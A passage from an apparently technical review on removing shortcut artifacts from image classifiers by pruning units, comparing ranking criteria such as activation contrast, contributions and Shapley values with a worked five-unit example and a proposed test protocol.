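Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another and recorded the confidence of the four leading classes. The watermark filters helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must also have used other features. They take this to confirm that the network works correctly on safes without a watermark. One photograph is weak evidence for that, and the paper reports another example in which the network depends strongly on an artifact. Zeroing a filter also removes its response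 to everything else in the image, so the change in confidence is not due only to the watermark.

The researchers also searched for other classes that use filter 361, one of these filters. They found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, where the filter also contributed to correct predictions. It also helps to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. The researchers warn that pruning the filter completely could harm those classes and suggest a correction for each affected class instead. Measuring the filter's importance only on photographs of safes would not reveal this harm.

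### SemanticLens and the melanoma classifier

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label units with a model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that matching images and text end up close together. They average the vectors of the images that most activate unit $k$ to get $\vartheta_k$. The unit's alignment with a list of artifact descriptions is

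$$a_k = \max_{c}\,\big[\cos(\vartheta_c, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)\big] ,$$

where $\vartheta_c$ is the vector of a description such as "ruler visible" and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is that of an empty description. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that has nothing to do with the description. Relevance propagation then shows how much each unit contributes to a class.

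They used this to audit a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin lesions, with a labelling model trained on skin images. Among the 512 units in the penultimate layer, they found one that detects blue band-aids, one that detects red skin and one that detects rulers. The network relied strongly on band-aids and red skin as evidence against melanoma. Rulers were slightly more relevant to melanoma than to other lesions.

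The team pruned 40 of the 512 units without retraining the network. They chose these units by label, although they had also measured relevance. For comparison, they retrained the network after removing training images with the artifacts and randomly overlaying artificial artifacts on others. Both approaches improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

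The two approaches differed much more when the researchers inserted artifacts (band-aids, rulers and red skin) into clean test images. Pruning reduced sensitivity to them only slightly, and adding a red tint still lowered the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced sensitivity to all three.

The red-skin result is not clear evidence against the choice of units. If red skin counts against melanoma, making an image redder should help the network recognise other lesions, but accuracy on those lesions fell. The tint covered the whole image, including the lesion, and colour is one of the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The test may therefore have changed a core feature as well as the artifact, and pruning red-skin detectors would not correct for the change in lesion colour. Retraining may also have had an advantage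 because the network had already seen artificial overlays.

These problems do not explain the weak results for rulers and band-aids, which the team copied from real photographs. Much of the effect probably came from other units that were not labeled as responding to artifacts. Dreyer and colleagues note that a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet has many units that respond to several unrelated things, and averaging the images for such a unit can produce a vector that matches no description well. On real photographs with red skin or band-aids, pruning made the class scores less extreme, so the selected units had some influence.

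### What the output test adds

Requiring a unit to pass both tests can only shorten the label test's list, so it would not have added the units that SemanticLens missed. Choosing among the 40 labelled units by relevance could have reduced sensitivity further only if some of them counteracted the shortcut. The output test is more useful for limiting the damage from pruning, because it can identify artifact detectors that are also necessary for classifying clean images.

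Neither the average contribution used for Salient ImageNet nor the validation accuracy used with MILAN isolates the artifact's effect. Causal use, or contrasted contribution where ablation is too slow, would suit the purpose better. The researcher would still need to check clean accuracy in every class that uses the unit.

A researcher with paired images, with and without the artifact, can measure a unit's causal use without a label, so the label mainly helps in understanding the unit. When the artifact is still unknown, labels can reveal it, as they did with the bird feeders and the watermarks shared across classes. The researcher can then make the paired images and choose units by their causal use.

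## From a ranking to a set of units: a worked comparison

Pruning removes a set of units, so a researcher has to turn a ranking into a set. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the criteria differ when each one chooses two units. A classifier has five units in its penultimate layer, and the researcher has pairs of images of malignant lesions, one with a patch and one without. The weight is the unit's head weight in the benign-minus-malignant gap.

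| Unit | Clean activation | Patched activation | Weight towards benign | Activation contrast | Dissection score (IoU) | Absolute contribution, patched image | Contrasted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.2 | +2.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | +3.0 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 2.7 | +1.2 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
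| E | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.3 |

Unit D detects malignant lesions and ignores patches. Unit B is the best patch detector, but its head weight is zero. The contrasted contributions add up to an artifact effect of 2.9. Adding a patch therefore raises the gap from −1.34 to 1.56, which changes the predicted label from malignant to benign.

Suppose D outputs zero on benign lesions and the other units behave as before. The next table shows the score gap in all four groups after removing the top two units by each criterion. A positive gap means the classifier predicts "benign".

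| Criterion | Units removed | Artifact effect left | Malignant, clean | Malignant, patched | Benign, clean | Benign, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9 | −1.34 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 4.56 |
| Activation contrast, or IoU | B, A | 0.9 | −1.54 | −0.64 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| Absolute contribution, patched image | D, C | 1.7 | 0.16 | 1.86 | 0.16 | 1.86 |
| Contrasted contribution | A, C | −0.3 | −3.04 | −3.34 | −0.04 | −0.34 |

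Activation contrast and IoU both select B, but removing B changes nothing, so the whole improvement comes from removing A. Activation contrast ranks E third, and removing it as well would raise the artifact effect from 0.9 to 1.2, because E pushes the classifier towards malignant when a patch is present.

Ranking by absolute contribution on patched images does worst. It removes the lesion detector, so benign and malignant lesions then get identical scores. The remaining artifact effect is also about the same as the average after removing two of the five units at random, which is 1.74.

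Removing A and C, the units selected by contrasted contribution, leaves the smallest artifact effect. But C adds 1.5 to the gap on clean images, and without A and C the gap for a clean benign lesion falls to −0.04, so the classifier labels it malignant. Removing B and A leaves a larger artifact effect but gets all four labels right, and removing A alone would do the same.

Fixing A and C at their clean values of 0.2 and 0.5, instead of zero, would add 1.7 to every gap. All four labels would then be right, and the artifact effect would still be −0.3. This works here because C has the same activation on every clean image. If C also varied with the lesion, a constant could not replace the evidence C provides.

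### Where the example favours attribution

The head is linear, so contrasted contribution equals causal use exactly. In an earlier layer, it would only estimate causal use. The zero weight on B is also an extreme choice. If all five units had the same positive weight, activation contrast and contrasted contribution would give the same ranking.

The image pairs also differ only in the patch. Suppose the researcher had used unpaired images in the ISIC proportions, where all patched images and 80% of clean ones are benign. The mean activation of D, the lesion detector, would be 0 on patched images and 0.4 on clean ones. Multiplying the difference of −0.4 by D's weight of −1.5 would give an apparent contribution of +0.6, ranking D third, behind A and C.

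An experiment on a language model supports ranking units by contrasts rather than plain averages. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), researchers switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when they chose the neurons whose impact differed most between random text and examples from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. It hardly changed when they chose neurons by average impact or at random. The experiment compared the same two kinds of ranking, although it concerned a useful ability rather than a shortcut.

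### Why the best set may not be at the top of any ranking

*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) defines an oracle subset as the set of a given size whose removal lowers accuracy the least. Suppose the best single unit to remove is unit 5, and the best pair is units 2 and 7. No ranking can give both answers, because a ranking that puts unit 5 first also has unit 5 in its top two.

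This can happen with a shortcut even under a linear head, where contributions add up. Suppose four units contribute 2.6, 2.0, 2.0 and −2.6 to an artifact effect of 4.0, and the aim is to bring that effect to zero. The best single unit to remove is the one that contributes 2.6, which leaves an effect of 1.4. The best pair to remove is the two units that contribute 2.0 each, which leaves 0, whereas removing the top two in the ranking would leave −0.6. The units with the largest contributions are therefore not always the best set to remove.

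Adamczewski and colleagues measured how much this matters for accuracy in a small digit classifier. They tested every set of up to five units in two layers and built the ranking that best matched the oracle subsets. For choosing units to remove, its overlap with those subsets was 1, a perfect match, in the 10-unit layer but only 0.74 in the 20-unit layer. Ranking the 20 units by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone gave an overlap of 0.33.

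The same team recommends the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages a unit's effect over all the orders in which units could join the layer. If $\nu(K)$ is the accuracy with only the units in $K$ present, and $\pi_i$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in the order $\pi$, then

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\nu(\pi_i \cup \{i\}) - \nu(\pi_i)\big] .$$

In the three-unit illustration, one unit adds 45 points of accuracy when it joins first and 5 when it joins last. Its Shapley value is 25, but removing it from the full layer lowers accuracy by only 5 points. Shapley values are impossible to calculate exactly for large layers, so they are estimated from a few random orders. In the 20-unit layer, using these estimates raised the overlap only from 0.33 to 0.37, leaving most of the gap to the best possible ranking.

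For a score gap under a linear head, a unit makes the same contribution in every order, so its Shapley value equals its causal use. Shapley values are therefore worth the extra computation only in earlier layers. Even there, they produce a ranking, so the problem of units 5, 2 and 7 remains.

The alternative is to search over sets directly. Five units have only 32 subsets, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs alone. A practical compromise is to take the 10 or 20 highest-ranked units and test combinations of those. This would miss a unit like C if the ranking were based on activation contrast.

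Sometimes no set of units is good enough. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a search for unbiased subnetworks inside trained classifiers. In its hardest test, on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, the correlation between colour and digit was 0.999. The original network scored 10% on unbiased images, which is chance, and the best subnetwork found without further training scored 15.7%. A rival method that used unbiased training images also failed. The researchers suggest that a good subnetwork may not exist in such cases, because the network may never have learned the digits' shapes.

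### Scoring once or after every removal

Under a linear head, removing one unit does not change what the others contribute to the score gap, so they do not need rescoring. In earlier layers, removing a unit can change the remaining scores. For example, when a later unit multiplies the outputs of two others, removing one leaves the other with no effect, and rescoring prevents a second, unnecessary removal. Rescoring does not help with redundant units that both start with a score of zero, because neither would reach the top of the ranking.

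Repeated scoring takes much more computation than scoring once if the scores come from ablation. To remove 20 units from a layer of 512, a researcher needs 512 passes over the images when scoring once, and 10,050 when scoring again before each removal. With gradient-based scores, each round needs only a forward and a backward pass, so scoring again adds little computation.

Most of the direct evidence comes from compression. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares scoring layers once with updating the scores during pruning, when removing a quarter of a language model's layers. Updating generally worked better, although scoring once was marginally better on a few datasets, including HellaSwag. The researchers suspect that differences between the training and test data made their accuracy-based score less reliable in those cases.

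In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared pruning in one step with pruning in several, mainly on image classifiers. One step tended to work better when they removed a small part of the network, and several steps when they removed a large part. Shortcut removal usually involves few units, which would favour a single step. But they also retrained the network after each step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescoring the units.

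*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) describes a procedure better suited to a frozen classifier. It removes a few units, recalculates the scores on the smaller network, and repeats until the network reaches the target size, training it only then. To remove a shortcut, the researcher would skip that final training and record the artifact effect after each step.

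### Retraining after pruning

All the comparisons in the five-unit example assume that the head stays fixed. Suppose the researcher removes A and C and then retrains the head on the original, biased images. Unit B still detects patches, and the head can now learn to use it. If B's weight rises from 0 to 1.0 and the other weights stay the same, the artifact effect returns to 2.7. B is therefore worth removing before retraining, even though it was not worth removing from the frozen classifier. This makes activation contrast, which ranks B first, more useful when retraining will follow.

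Retraining also makes ablation a poor guide to final accuracy. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested the long-standing assumption that the best units to remove are those whose removal raises the training loss least. They pruned many sets of units from the same network, recorded the loss, retrained each pruned network and measured its test accuracy. If the assumption held, loss before retraining would have a clearly negative rank correlation with accuracy afterwards.

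In a very small digit classifier, pruned networks with lower loss before retraining tended to have higher accuracy afterward. When between 20% and 60% of one layer was removed, Kendall's correlation between the two, which compares the order of every pair of results, ranged from −0.41 to −0.76. In larger networks, with half of the units removed from most layers, the correlation was 0.02 for a ResNet-56, 0.01 for a VGG-19 and 0.19 for a ResNet-18. For the VGG-19, 71.2% of the randomly chosen sets ended with higher accuracy than the set with the lowest loss before retraining. Pruning a ResNet-50 in five steps, with retraining after each, did not restore a useful correlation.

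These results do not count against ablation as a test of a frozen classifier. Feng and colleagues say that the assumption can still hold without retraining. They also removed far more of each network than removing a shortcut would normally require, and they measured overall performance instead of an artifact effect. The results do suggest measuring the artifact effect again after any retraining.

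### Choosing the cut-off with few minority images

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many units to remove. In an experiment on hair colour in CelebA, *Out of Spuriousity* reports that average accuracy changed little until pruning exceeded about 70% of the parameters. Worst-group accuracy varied much more over the same range, with the best results at 40% to 50%.

Worst-group accuracy can also fall if the correction goes too far. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a method that changes one weight per class by an adjustable amount. When the amount was too large, a different group became the worst one, because classifying that group correctly still required the removed feature. The researchers suggest finding the right amount by binary search, treating an amount as too large if it changes which group is worst or greatly lowers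 average accuracy. In the five-unit example, removing A corrects the errors on patched malignant lesions, but removing C as well makes benign lesions the worst group.

Both approaches require enough images from the rare groups. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods of correcting a biased ResNet-18 when such images were scarce. Eight of their nine dataset versions had only 1,000 training and validation images in total, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. For four of the methods, they chose the final model by validation accuracy averaged over the groups. None of the five methods prunes units, so the study is only indirect evidence about cut-offs.

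The validation scores were often misleading. P-ClArC removes an artifact's direction from the activations of a chosen layer. On one version of the CelebA hair-colour task, its validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but its test accuracy was highest at layer 6. With another method and automatically generated group labels, the setting with the best validation score did poorly on the test images, although one of the other top 20 settings would have done well. Delzer and Bender suggest that methods with fewer settings to tune had less of this problem because there were fewer chances to pick a setting that scored well on validation by luck.

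The number of units to prune is also a setting, so the same problem should arise. If a pruned classifier gets half of a minority group right, and the validation set has only two images from that group, it has a one-in-four chance of getting both right and appearing perfect. If a researcher tried 20 cut-offs that each produced a classifier with this accuracy, and the results were independent, at least one would appear perfect 99.7% of the time. Neighbouring cut-offs give similar classifiers, so the real risk is lower, but it would still be sensible to compare five cut-offs instead of 500.

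Paired images can make up for the shortage when the artifact is easy to insert. For ISIC, a researcher can hold back some of the more than 1,500 malignant training images and paste patches into copies of them. Each pair also gives a numerical artifact effect, which is more informative than whether a prediction is correct. The researcher can then choose the cut-off that brings the average effect closest to zero while keeping clean accuracy above a fixed minimum in every class. In the five-unit example, this rule would rule out removing A and C because accuracy on clean benign lesions would fall too low. The pasted patches may differ from real ones, so any real images from the rare group are best kept for the final test.

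### A test protocol

A fair comparison of criteria needs three separate sets of paired images: one for ranking the units, one for choosing the cut-off and one for the final measurement. The final set should contain different lesions and patches, including new colours and sizes. Otherwise, a ranking that works only on the patches used to produce it could score well.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) provides a good model for the measurement. The researchers marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by their link to that region. They then kept this ranking and zeroed channels on all the Birman test images from the top down, from the bottom up and in random order. Compared with random order, the classifier's confidence fell faster with top-down removal through the middle and later parts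 of the curve, and held up better with bottom-up removal through the middle. A tail is a core feature, but the same three curves would work for a watermark or a patch if they plotted the artifact effect instead of confidence.

Random removals need to match the selected units in number and layer, and the researcher should repeat them with many different draws. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) includes a control of this kind for an audio model, in which switching off 26 neurons tied to classical music and jazz affected classification more than switching off 26 random ones. Such a control can be too easy to beat if many units do nothing, which may be true of the roughly 850 "fishing" units that Bai and colleagues pruned without losing accuracy. A stricter version draws the random units from those whose average contribution on clean images is similar to that of the selected units.

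The rotation control that Darbinyan and colleagues used with newly trained heads also works with a frozen one. After rotating the layer, the researcher scores the new coordinates and removes the top ones. If $q$ is the unit-length direction of a rotated coordinate and $z$ is the layer's output, removing that coordinate gives

$$z' = z - (q \cdot z)\,q ,$$

which goes into the original head. If rotated coordinates do as well as native units at the same cut-off, the native units have no special role in the shortcut.

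In that case it may be better to remove a direction chosen for the artifact, as P-ClArC does. In the five-unit example, the patch changes the activations by $(2.0,\ 3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 1.5)$. Removing this direction reduces the artifact effect to zero and leaves gaps of −1.57 for malignant lesions and 1.43 for benign ones, with or without a patch. Pruning any pair of units gives a worse result. The example again favors the method, because it assumes that a patch changes every image in exactly the same way. A comparison of pruning criteria should still include a learned direction, to measure how much performance is lost by removing only whole units.

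The results should include accuracy for every combination of class and artifact, along with the artifact effect for each class, because average accuracy over groups can rise while accuracy on one group falls. When Delzer and Bender retrained the head on one version of the hair-colour task, average group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

### The missing comparison

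No published study appears to rank units by activation contrast, mask overlap and output contribution for the same shortcut, then grade the three rankings by ablation. The closest is probably *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which compares two attribution rankings with random removal. One ranks units by their conductance for the whole image, and the other by their contribution through the pixels inside a chosen box.

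In a photograph with two traffic lights, the researchers drew the box around the right-hand light and removed the top 1% of units in a convolutional layer by the box-based ranking. The classifier's confidence was still 0.9958, but its attribution moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. The ranking had therefore found units tied to the boxed region, and the classifier could make the same prediction without them. But the traffic light was a core feature rather than a shortcut, and the study did not rank units by activation contrast or mask overlap.

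The ISIC patches would suit the full comparison, since artifact labels, masks and a way of making image pairs already exist for them.
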